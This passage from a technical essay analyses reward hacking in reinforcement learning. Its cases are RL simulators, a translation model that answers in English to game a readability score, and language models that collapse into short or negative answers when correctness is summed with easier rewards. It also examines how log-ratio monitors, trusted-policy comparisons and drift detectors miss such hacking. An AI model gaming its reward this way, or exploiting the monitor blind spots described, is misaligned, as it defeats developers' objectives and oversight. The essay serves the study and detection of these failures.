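When the reward uses average speed instead of commute time, the log does not show that a driver is stuck on the ramp. In the example with 21 cars, the logarithm of average speed rises by only 0.06. The braking term might fall by more and trigger an alarm, but the raw averages would then show faster and smoother traffic, which is what the designers wanted. Measuring speed only near the merge creates the same problem, because the log omits delays elsewhere.

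The pandemic agent is even harder to catch. Larger networks imposed restrictions before many infections were visible, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. If both penalties halve, their shares and log-ratio stay the same, and the raw averages look like a success because the log doesn't include public anger at a lockdown without visible cause.

The insulin agent's reward has only one term, so that term's share is always 100 per cent. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved, which no analysis of the health risk alone could have revealed.

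The pacifist version of *Riverraid* shows a further limit, which is that long survival with few shots can come from either skilled flying or a bug. Larger networks mostly survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so the faulty reward did no harm. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running.

Of the five faults that lowered the true reward, only the one involving lane changes leaves the damaged quantity in the log. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this point for language models whose answers are scored by an automatic checker. If two possible worlds differ in which answers are really correct, but the checker gives the same scores in both, training produces the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and updates. Any monitor that follows fixed rules and uses only this record must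 then make the same decision in both worlds, even though hacking occurs in only one. Log-ratios are calculated from the record, so the proof applies to them too.

### When the terms are costs

Most of the terms in these simulators are penalties. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020), which introduced the pandemic simulator, gives the original reward:

r = −0.4 · max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 · (stage/4)^1.5 − 0.02 · |change of stage|

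Here n is the number of critically ill patients, C is the hospital's capacity, and the stage runs from 0 to 4. With 15 patients and a capacity of 10, the hospital term is −0.2. The strictest stage subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and stage 2 subtracts 0.035.

All three terms are costs, so reversing their signs gives valid shares of the total cost. But if the agent keeps every simulated town in a batch within its hospital's capacity, as it should, the hospital term averages zero and its log-ratios are undefined.

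Traffic rewards can mix positive and negative terms, because speed adds to the reward and acceleration subtracts from it. If speed contributes 5 and acceleration −4, the total is 1 and their shares are 500 and −400 per cent. The repairs for penalties described earlier make it possible to take logarithms, but a ratio between a gain and a penalty no longer describes the make-up of the reward.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

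Pan and colleagues proposed a different kind of detector, which ignores the reward and looks at what the agent does. It needs a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable, for which they used small or medium-sized networks. The unknown agent runs in the simulator, and at regular intervals the detector compares its probabilities for each action with those the trusted policy would have had in the same situation. One measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is

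Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√dP − √dQ)²

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Another is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. The detector then takes the mean or the range of these differences over the whole run.

One of the researchers labelled 74 agents as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, leaving out the ambiguous ones. Each score below is the probability that a random problematic agent is rated more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

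| Task | Problematic agents | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, narrow scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging, wrong measure | 7 of 23 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Pandemic, wrong measure | 6 of 13 | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

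Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task, and a developer would not know in advance which detector to use. The samples are also tiny. The 81.0 per cent in the first row means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of problematic agents caught. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, no better than flagging all ten agents would.

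The approach can miss small differences in action that add up. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from the insulin simulator, with the fault reversed so that health is the true objective and the reward favours saving money. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the trusted policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far out of the healthy range. Comparing the situations the two policies reach would reveal this.

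The researchers tested both comparisons as penalties during training. Without a penalty, the insulin agent's true reward was −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the trusted policy. At the best penalty strengths, penalizing differences in action raised it to −73,400, and penalizing differences in the situations reached raised it to −47,600. In traffic, the two penalties did almost equally well. The researchers could identify the best strength in each case only because they knew the true reward.

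Even a comparison of situations can fail, because a better policy also differs from the trusted one. Let J be the reward a policy earns, D its distance from the trusted policy and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the trusted policy earns 1, a better policy earns 2 at a distance of 1, and a hacking policy earns 5. The better policy beats the trusted one on J − λD only if λ is below 1. With λ below 1, it beats the hacking policy only if the hacking policy's distance is greater than 4. In many of the small grid worlds that *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined, no value of λ put the better policy ahead of both. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the idea of distance from a starting point to language models by counting outputs that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

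In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead use the trusted policy to help correct the faulty reward. They show an evaluator pairs of runs, one from the trusted policy and one from the agent, and ask which is better. They learn a correction to the reward from the answers, retrain the agent and repeat. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and a grid world, agents trained on the repaired rewards did better than the trusted policy. The method still worked well when they replaced that policy with a randomly initialised one. The evaluator was a program that knew the true reward, with some noise added, so the experiments do not show how well people would judge 300 steps of traffic or a long course of insulin.

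## A translation model that gained readability and lost accuracy

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters each (Sarashina, Qwen and Llama) to translate English into accurate, readable Japanese. Their paper, *MO-GRPO*, gives the average of each reward term before and after training, which Pan and colleagues did not publish.

The reward was the sum of two terms. BLEURT, a trained model, scores how closely a translation matches the meaning of a reference translation. jReadability, a formula developed for learners of Japanese, scores how easy the text is to read. After training with GRPO, Llama's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

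For one source sentence, about technology and working from home, Llama's "Japanese translation" was a 14-word English paraphrase that began "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot". It scored 0.99 for readability, while an actual Japanese translation, from a model trained with a different method, scored 0.40. The BLEURT term should have prevented this by penalizing the English heavily, but the English sentence scored 0.57 and the Japanese one 0.69. Answering in English therefore lost 0.12 on BLEURT and gained 0.59 on readability.

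The formula helps explain the high score. According to PyPI's *jReadability*, the page for a Python version of it, a text starts at 11.724 points and loses some for long sentences and for its percentages of Chinese-origin words, native Japanese words, verbs and particles. If the software counts English words as none of these, the paraphrase loses only 0.056 points per word and ends up at 10.9. The easiest level for Japanese texts stops at 6.5. (Ichihara and colleagues report the score on a different scale, on which their best examples get about 1.)

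### Why readability steered the training

Ichihara and colleagues ask how strongly an answer's advantage A under GRPO, its standardised total reward, correlates with a single term Rᵢ. Write R for the total, σᵢ for the standard deviation of the term and σ for that of the total. With a large group of answers,

corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + the sum of Rᵢ's covariances with the other terms) / (σᵢσ)

A term's effect on learning depends on how much it varies between answers and how it varies with the other terms. The averages do not appear in this formula.

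Their example has two independent terms that each average 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or 5.10, so the terms' correlations with the total are 1/5.10 and 5/5.10. The table adds a second version, in which the term with a standard deviation of 1 has an average of 9.

| | Steady term | Variable term |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 5 |
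| Share of the average reward, averages 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the average reward, averages 9 and 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the variance | 4% | 96% |
| Correlation with the advantage | 0.20 | 0.98 |

In the second version, the variable term supplies a tenth of the reward but almost all of the training signal, so a developer who watches each term's share of the reward would probably worry about the wrong term.

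A negative correlation between the two terms can make things worse. Suppose it is −0.5. Their covariance is then −2.5, the variance of the total is 1 + 25 − 5 = 21, and the steady term's correlation with the advantage is (1 − 2.5)/4.58, or −0.33. Answers that do well on the steady term now tend to become less likely, even though the designers reward that term. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation between the terms is below −0.2.

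Something similar may have happened to Llama's accuracy. Within each type of text, the readability of its untrained translations had a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 0.08 for accuracy. Readability made up 51 per cent of the average reward but, ignoring covariance, 88 per cent of the reward's variance. A correlation below −0.38 between the two terms would have been enough for training to push against accuracy, but Ichihara and colleagues do not report that correlation. These figures are only approximate, because the standard deviations were measured across different source sentences, whereas GRPO compares eight translations of the same one.

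A term can have a high variance share without being exploited. In another experiment, the rewards were three measurements of the value of each of 50 options, with very different amounts of noise. Noise in one measurement dominated the total, so GRPO learned slowly, or failed to learn, from the two steadier ones. A term's variance can also disappear once an exploit is complete. If all eight translations of a sentence are in English and score 0.99 for readability, readability no longer affects learning for that sentence, even though its share of the average reward is at its highest.

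### Equal influence for every term

The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to standardise each term separately and then add up the results:

A = (R₁ − mean of R₁)/σ₁ + (R₂ − mean of R₂)/σ₂ + …

If two terms have a correlation of ρ, each now has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage. That is 0.71 if the terms are independent and 0.5 if ρ is −0.5, so neither term is negatively correlated with the advantage. Weights and zero points no longer matter, because standardising removes both. Designers who want one term to count for more have to apply the weight after standardising, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO.

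The drawback of MO-GRPO is that it can turn small differences into large ones. Ichihara and colleagues give an example of three outputs that score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one term and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on another. The GRPO formula gives advantages of −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19. The MO-GRPO formula gives −0.30, 0.46 and −0.16, so training makes the output with the highest total reward less likely. This is reasonable if 0.05 is really much worse than 0.13 on the second term, but a mistake if the difference is noise.

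### Nine trained models

Ichihara and colleagues trained each of the three models with GRPO, with MO-GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini, whose verdicts were not used in training, then compared each trained model's translations with those of its base model on both accuracy and readability for children and non-native speakers. The changes in readability's share and in ln(jReadability/BLEURT) are new calculations from the published averages.

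| Model and method | Accuracy | Readability | Change in readability's share (points) | Change in log-ratio | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRPO | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 9.2 | 0.38 | 35.6% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 6.6 | 0.27 | 66.0% |
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.67 → 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.17 | 42.6% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 53.0% |
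| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 76.8% |
| Sarashina, Dr. GRPO | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 68.4% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 88.8% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Dr. GRPO | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 69.6% |

Larger shifts tend to come with worse judgments (correlation −0.76). For each base model, GRPO produced the largest shift and the lowest preference. The order of the last five rows means little, because rounding in the published scores can change a log-ratio shift by up to 0.03.

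No single threshold for the shift separates the models that got worse from those that got better. Sarashina shifted by 0.27 under GRPO and the judge still preferred it to its base model, while Llama shifted by only 0.17 under Dr. GRPO and got worse. A threshold of 0.1 would raise four alarms, two of them for models the judge preferred to their base models.

Those two alarms were at least partly right, though. In one example, Sarashina followed its Japanese translation with an English note on why the text was suitable for elementary school children, and scored 0.77 for readability, compared with 0.57 for the MO-GRPO version. Qwen left the title of an artwork in English and scored 1.0. Training apparently improved these models in other ways while they exploited the readability term. Both did better with MO-GRPO, so comparing them only with the base model understates the harm from that exploitation.

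A developer could have used the change in accuracy instead of the log-ratio. The four models with shifts above 0.1 are the same four whose accuracy fell, and the judge preferred them least. Across the nine data points, the change in accuracy has a correlation of 0.70 with the judge's preference, which is about as good as the log-ratio.

In the best result, the judge preferred Qwen's translations after MO-GRPO in 88.8 per cent of cases, even though their average accuracy did not change and their readability rose by just 0.01. The two reward terms therefore measured little of what the judge liked about the new translations.

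An unusual starting point can also hide a problem from a detector that looks for changes. Ichihara and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Llama 3 8B, which scored 0.89 for readability and 0.59 for accuracy before any training, almost the same as the small Llama after it had learned to write in English. GRPO then shifted the log-ratio by only 0.07, so such a detector would probably not have flagged this run. The paper does not report how often the larger model answered in English.

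### With two terms, the share is enough

If s is readability's share of the reward, then accuracy's share is 1 − s and

ln(jReadability/BLEURT) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The log-ratio depends only on the share and always rises with it, so a limit of 0.41 on the log-ratio raises the same alarms as a limit of 60 per cent on the share. Near 50 per cent, a change in the log-ratio is about four times the change in the share, so the models rank in the same order in both columns of the table.

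With two terms, ranking runs by change in share and by change in log-ratio can give different orders only if the runs start from different shares. In an experiment on following instructions, the terms were a quality score and a score for keeping to a suitable length. GRPO raised Qwen's average quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its average length score from 0.42 to 0.36. The quality score's share rose by 1.2 points, from 93.0 to 94.2 per cent, and the log-ratio rose by 0.20. In translation, Qwen had a larger change in share but a smaller change in log-ratio.

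Among runs with the same starting shares, log-ratios can rank runs differently from the largest change in share only if there are three or more terms. Suppose two runs start at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The first ends at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, so its largest change in share is 10 points and its Aitchison distance is 0.34. The second ends at 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so its largest change is only 5 points, but its Aitchison distance is 0.64. The log-ratio method ranks the second run higher because the share of its smallest term halved.

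### Chinese translations and a score that changes sign

For English-to-Chinese translation, Ichihara and colleagues measured readability with TRank, a score that is higher for more difficult text. The published averages run from −2.44 to −3.20, so anyone who starts from these figures cannot complete the first step.

During training, however, the researchers multiplied the score by −1 so that easier text would earn more. With the sign that the models were actually trained on, all the averages are positive and the calculation works:

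| Model and method | Change in ln(readability/accuracy) | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 0.40 | 28.3% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.31 | 33.2% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.19 | 53.9% |
| Qwen, Dr. GRPO | 0.09 | 62.4% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.04 | 68.1% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.02 | 71.7% |

This time the order matches the judge's preferences perfectly, but accuracy alone would again have matched them nearly as well. It fell by 0.09, 0.07 and 0.02 in the first three rows and did not fall in the others. A language detector gave more direct evidence of the exploit. It classified 14.7 per cent of the base Llama's outputs as not Chinese, compared with 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO.

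The researchers then closed the loophole by giving every non-Chinese output a TRank score of 10, which becomes −10 when the sign is reversed. In this version, Llama's readability term averaged −1.39 before training and 0.66 after GRPO. Because the starting average is negative, the log-ratio is undefined before training and readability's share of the total is a meaningless 199 per cent.

Adding 10 to the term makes both averages positive, and the log-ratio then rises by 0.20. Adding 2 also makes them positive, but the log-ratio rises by 1.46. Neither number indicates that the model had improved, although only 1.2 per cent of its outputs were now not in Chinese and the judge preferred it to the base model in 71.5 per cent of cases.

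### Later methods

GDPO also standardises each term separately and then rescales the sum across the whole batch. On hard competition problems, the smallest model that Liu and colleagues trained answered 29.4 per cent correctly after training with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. It had scored 29.8 per cent before training, when nine in ten of its answers were over the length limit. Correctness dropped early in training under both methods but recovered better with GDPO.

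*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum can steer a model towards the easier terms even when every term is meaningful. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give an example in which one of three terms accounts for 91.1 per cent of the variance of the total. They keep the summed reward but divide it by a number based on the correlations between terms. This multiplies every advantage within a group of answers by the same factor, so the most variable term still dominates, but it changes how much each question counts relative to the others. Their largest coding model averaged 51.5 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 48.9 for GDPO and 47.3 for GRPO.

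Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, combine separate standardisation with a monitor that tracks shares of variance. A preference model rates each answer along three learned dimensions. If αₗ is a dimension's current share of the variance and αₗ(0) its share at the start, the monitor computes

D = α₁ ln(α₁/α₁(0)) + α₂ ln(α₂/α₂(0)) + α₃ ln(α₃/α₃(0))

When D exceeds 0.2, a controller reduces the weight of the dimensions that have grown and restricts how far the policy can move. If all three shares start equal and one grows while the other two shrink equally, the growing share has to reach about 64 per cent to trigger the controller. After five passes through the training data, the model's win rate on a standard benchmark was 56.5 per cent with the controller and 47.8 without it. A limit of 0.05 for D gave slightly worse results than no controller,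 because it also suppressed useful changes.

This is some evidence that watching the make-up of a reward can help, but Umer and colleagues measured the quality of the final model, not how often the alarms were right. It is also unclear why the controller helped so early. After three passes, the run without it had reached a D of only 0.11, well below the limit, yet it was already 3.7 points behind. D may have crossed the limit briefly at an earlier step.

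Giving reward terms equal influence also does not protect a term that is much harder to satisfy than the others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for answers that were negative numbers, and the models trained with MO-GRPO answered almost every problem with a negative number.

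## Correctness displaced by rewards for short, negative or fast answers

Li and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia and Amazon, trained Qwen and Llama models on two rewards at once. One was always for a correct answer, and the other was for something much easier, such as a mathematics answer of under 200 tokens, a negative final answer or a program that finishes quickly. In most runs that treated the two rewards equally, the model learned to collect the easy one and stopped solving the problems.

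One problem is to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone works it out in 205 tokens and gets the right answer, 4. A model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity gives the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

### Why the easier term wins

The paper explains the takeover with a small mathematical model, in which a policy can give an easy answer, a serious answer or a useless one that earns nothing. An easy answer always earns the point for the second term, and with probability η it happens to be correct as well. A serious answer earns both points with the same probability η. Otherwise it earns the correctness point with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. The average totals are

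easy answer: 1 + η

serious answer: 2η + (1 − η)ρ

so the easy answer is ahead by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, serious answers are correct 91 per cent of the time and easy ones only 10 per cent, but easy answers earn 1.10 points on average and serious ones 1.01.

Li and colleagues prove that whenever η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO on such a sum moves all the probability to the easy answer, whatever mix the policy starts with. To compare the two answers, suppose the same random draw sets both scores. With probability η, each answer earns two points. Otherwise, the easy answer always earns one point, while the serious answer earns one or none. The easy answer therefore never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. A higher score never lowers an answer's advantage under GRPO, so the easy answer has the larger advantage on average. Training makes it more common, which gives it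 more chances to be reinforced.

Easy answers can take over slowly. In a calculation that starts with 45 per cent serious answers and 5 per cent easy ones, the share of serious answers rises at first, and easy answers take about 10,000 updates to reach 99 per cent. The theorem ignores sampling noise and depends mainly on the assumption that the easy answer always earns its reward. It does not cover MO-GRPO, which standardises each term separately and, in some versions of the model, continues to favour serious answers.

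Whether the takeover counts as specification gaming depends on the true objective. If only correctness matters, it counts whenever ρ is above zero. If brevity also has value of its own, it counts only if ρ times the true value of correctness exceeds the true value of brevity.

A smaller weight on the second term would put serious answers ahead on average, but GRPO partly cancels this effect. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short ones get an advantage of 1.73 whether the reward for brevity is 1 point or 0.001. The smaller Qwen model solved 6.8 per cent of the problems before training. At that rate, at least 57 per cent of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one.

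### What happened in training

The mathematics runs lasted 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, and the researchers tested the models on 1,498 held-out problems. The reward for negative answers copies a flaw that Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built into a grader in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, so that it accepted any negative number as correct. Only about 5 per cent of the true answers are negative.

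The table shows pass@4, the proportion of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, for Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
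| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Reward only if both terms are met | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Second term counts only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

Under the equal sum, 99.9 per cent of the smaller model's answers were negative. With the brevity term, its answers shrank to an average of 9 tokens.

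Lowering the weight on the second term delayed the collapse but did not reliably prevent it. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 when rewarding the smaller model for negative answers, and every run ended with nearly 100 per cent negative answers and 2 to 3 per cent correct ones. A weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in the larger model when the second term rewarded negative answers, but not when it rewarded short ones. With the two terms weighted equally, a still larger model, with 30 billion parameters, matched its correctness-only reference for most of training, then fell from about 71 to 4 per cent correct.

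Correctness also fell when the second term rewarded fast programs. With a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, the average running time of the smaller model's programs fell from 359 milliseconds under correctness-only training to 12, and its pass@4 fell from 0.325 to 0.096. A stricter version rewarded programs that stopped within 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program met. In that run, 98.4 per cent of programs stopped at once and none of the 1,480 test programs was correct.

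### Negative answers and the log-ratio

All log-ratios in this section are new calculations from the published rates on held-out problems. They use the average proportion of correct answers, which is closer to what a reward log contains than pass@4 is.

For the smaller model, negative answers rose from 0.7 to 99.9 per cent under the equal sum, while correct answers fell from 6.8 to 2.1 per cent. The log-ratio of negative to correct answers rose by 6.1, compared with 0.1 under correctness-only training. For the larger model, it rose by 5.6 under the equal sum and fell by 0.3 under correctness-only training. Any reasonable limit on the rise would flag both equal-sum runs and neither correctness-only run.

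Raw shares show the displacement just as well. In the smaller model, the negative-answer term's share rose from 9 to 98 per cent after training on the summed reward, but only to 10 per cent after training on correctness alone.

The ratio does have an advantage over the raw rate of negative answers. That rate rose fivefold in the healthy run, from 0.7 to 3.6 per cent, presumably because a model that solves more problems also gets more of the truly negative answers right. An alarm based on the rate alone could easily have gone off. Correct answers rose by nearly the same factor, so the ratio changed little.

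Comparing reward terms would not have worked on the grader that Wang and colleagues built, because it gave a single score and the log would have had only one term. A negative number earned the same point as a correct answer, and some of their models kept their reasoning intact but put a minus sign in front of the final answer.

### Legitimate brevity

The remedy in the last row of the first table rewards brevity only in correct answers. Two models trained this way became much briefer and still solved problems, so a detector should not flag them.

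| Model and reward | Short answers | Correct answers | Change in ln(short/correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 2.4% | 6.8% | |
| 1.7B, correctness only | 11.4% | 31.0% | 0.04 |
| 1.7B, brevity only if correct | 55.0% | 28.2% | 1.71 |
| 1.7B, equal sum | 100.0% | 11.9% | 3.17 |
| 4B, before training | 1.1% | 4.9% | |
| 4B, correctness only | 19.9% | 50.3% | 0.57 |
| 4B, brevity only if correct | 70.5% | 43.8% | 1.97 |
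| 4B, equal sum | 100.0% | 20.7% | 3.07 |

The legitimate gains move the log-ratio by 1.7 and 2.0, more than half as far as the collapses. A limit of 2.5 would separate the two kinds of run, but nobody could have chosen it without seeing the results. Alarms on the legitimate runs would be partly justified, since those two models solved 9 and 13 per cent fewer problems than their correctness-only references.

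A developer who logs brevity points only when they count would see an even smaller difference. In the smaller model, the log-ratio of short correct answers to all correct answers rises by 1.9 in the legitimate run and would rise by 2.4 if the model gave only short answers.

Liu and colleagues provide a second test, in which they rewarded answers for staying under 4,000 tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters using GDPO changed its accuracy little on every benchmark, but many more of its answers met the limit. On a set of relatively easy problems, the proportion within the limit rose from 74.0 to 99.9 per cent and the log-ratio of length to correctness rose by 0.30. On a harder set, the proportion rose from 42.8 to 99.7 per cent and the log-ratio by 0.83. On the hardest, the proportion rose from 14.4 to 99.8 per cent and the log-ratio by 1.98. Since these shifts differed only because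 of the problems, a threshold for the shift set on one mix of prompts may not suit another.

Raw correctness can also mislead. In both collapsed brevity runs, the models solved more problems than before training, and the larger one solved four times as many. The untrained models' answers averaged almost 500 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off, whereas short guesses could be counted. The failure shows up only in comparison with the correctness-only run, and even then the gap can be small. When Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems too hard for it, correctness-only training reached 20.1 per cent, while the collapsed model reached 17.2 per cent with 8-token answers.

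### How early a warning could come

In the training curves of both Qwen models, the rate of short or negative answers rises before correctness falls, so a log contains some warning. How soon a chart would detect the rise depends on the statistic it plots.

Suppose every step produces 256 independent answers. At the starting rate of 0.7 per cent, a batch contains 1.8 negative answers on average, and 17 per cent of batches contain none. The log-ratio is undefined for those batches, and the value chosen to replace it can determine how large the next change looks. If the developer skips them and sets limits three standard deviations above the average, the raw rate triggers an alarm at 6 negative answers. The log-ratio triggers one only at about 11, if correctness has not changed, because logarithms exaggerate the ordinary variation between one, two and three negative answers.

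The raw rate therefore gives an earlier warning, but it would raise a false alarm in the correctness-only run, where negative answers ended up at 9 in 256. Averaging over several steps before taking logarithms would reduce the noise and the number of zeros but delay detection.

A zero can also appear at the end of a run, when no correct programs are left. The log-ratio of instantly stopping programs to correct ones is then undefined, and software that skips undefined values would drop the worst steps from the chart. The raw average for correctness would still clearly show the failure, because it would be zero.

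An early alarm does not predict how a run will end. After the early dip in correctness in the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, the model trained with GDPO kept improving, but the GRPO model's correctness began to fall again after about step 400. By then the average length score was nearly perfect in both runs, so it had little room to rise. The longest answer in each batch grew longer under GRPO, but this hardly affects the average score.

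### Three terms at once

Li and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. When the three rewards were added with equal weight, brevity became dominant first, followed by negative answers. The table compares this run with one that rewarded brevity and negative answers only when the answer was correct, again for the smaller Qwen model.

| | Correct | Short | Negative |
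|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Rate after training, equal sum | 1.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Change in share (points) | −67.9 | 25.4 | 42.5 |
| Change in clr | −3.86 | 1.32 | 2.55 |
| Rate after training, others only if correct | 25.5% | 59.4% | 3.2% |
| Change in share (points) | −39.7 | 43.2 | −3.4 |
| Change in clr | −0.70 | 1.19 | −0.50 |

In the collapsed run, shares and clr values rank the changes in the same order, and correctness moves most in both. A developer who suspects the term that moved most would therefore suspect correctness, the term that was displaced. Correctness actually fell to about a quarter of its starting rate, while short answers became 42 times as common and negative answers 143 times as common.

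The second run raises more doubt about the method because both measures show correctness shrinking relative to the other reward terms, even though the model solved almost four times as many problems as before.

Of the two terms that gained, negative answers score well above brevity on the clr. But both ended at 100 per cent, so the gap of 1.23 reflects only how rare negative answers were at the start. It doesn't show which exploit came first or did more damage. To learn that, a developer needs the order in which the two curves rose.

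Omitting a term from the log changes which term appears to have displaced correctness. If the log omits negative answers, brevity appears to be the only term that gained, and its clr rises by 2.59 instead of 1.32. If the log omits brevity, negative answers appear to be the only cause. The log-ratio of short to correct answers rises by 5.18 whether or not negative answers are recorded, as subcompositional coherence requires, but its interpretation depends on which other terms are in the log.

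Greenacre has argued before that coherence need not be exact. In *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, Greenacre and Erb (2026) go further and argue that it doesn't matter when the data include every part. Their main example is a survey of how 980 people in Britain spent 24 hours. Time added to one activity must come from another, so Greenacre and Erb read negative correlations between activities as real trade-offs. They analyse the shares directly, which also means they don't have to replace the zeros that make up almost half of the survey's values.

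A developer knows every term in the reward, so a reward log is complete in this sense. The argument supports using raw shares, and in these runs they worked as well as log-ratios. However, a reward has no fixed total like the 24 hours in a day, so a model can gain on one term without losing on another. In the collapsed run, the sum of the three rates rose from 0.10 to 2.02. Greenacre and Erb allow for changing totals in a second example, the stomach contents of fish, where they suggest the total may be worth including in the analysis.

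### Drift as a sign of a shortcut

Li and colleagues propose a different signal for deciding which term to trust. Before the main run, they train the base model on each term alone for 300 steps and measure how far its behaviour has moved. They draw answers y from the newly trained model and compute

drift = average of ln(probability of y after training / probability of y before training) ÷ average length of y in tokens

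The term with the smallest drift becomes the "anchor", which takes priority in the main run. The idea is that a shortcut is usually something the base model almost never does. If a model comes to always give an answer that the base model gave once in a thousand times, the logarithm for that answer is 6.9. If the base model gave the answer half the time, the logarithm is only 0.7.

Drift is measured on answers from the trained model because answers from the base model would rarely include the new behaviour, so the measure would barely register how unusual it is. In the larger Qwen model, using the base model's answers gave a drift of 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the anchor. Using the trained model's answers gave 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Across the eight combinations of model and second term, the second term drifted between 2.8 and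 23 times as far as correctness, so the method chose correctness as the anchor every time.

Li and colleagues divide drift by length to make answers of different lengths comparable, which is reasonable, but for brevity this choice may decide which term ranks first. If the brevity model's answers were about 9 tokens long and the correctness model's about 310, as they were at the end of the main runs, the drift per answer would be roughly 38 for brevity and 313 for correctness, the reverse of the per-token order.

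They also warn that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true objective, and that the method needs at least one term without a rare shortcut. The correctness check was sound in their experiments, but Wang and colleagues describe a case where it was not, because the prompts contained the answers disguised as problem numbers. Drift from the base model grew in much the same way in models that copied the answers and in models that had none to copy. Their detector cuts the model's reasoning short at several points and forces an answer. A model that can earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning has probably not solved the problem. This worked better than having a larger model read the reasoning, but it requires extra sampling and does not work if the model answers without reasoning.

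### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Once they have an anchor, Li and colleagues make the other terms conditional on it. With correctness P and a second term A, both either 0 or 1, the reward is

R = P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With their default of λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. A short wrong answer always gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive. In the mathematical model, this is enough to move all the probability to serious answers, provided that they are sometimes correct.

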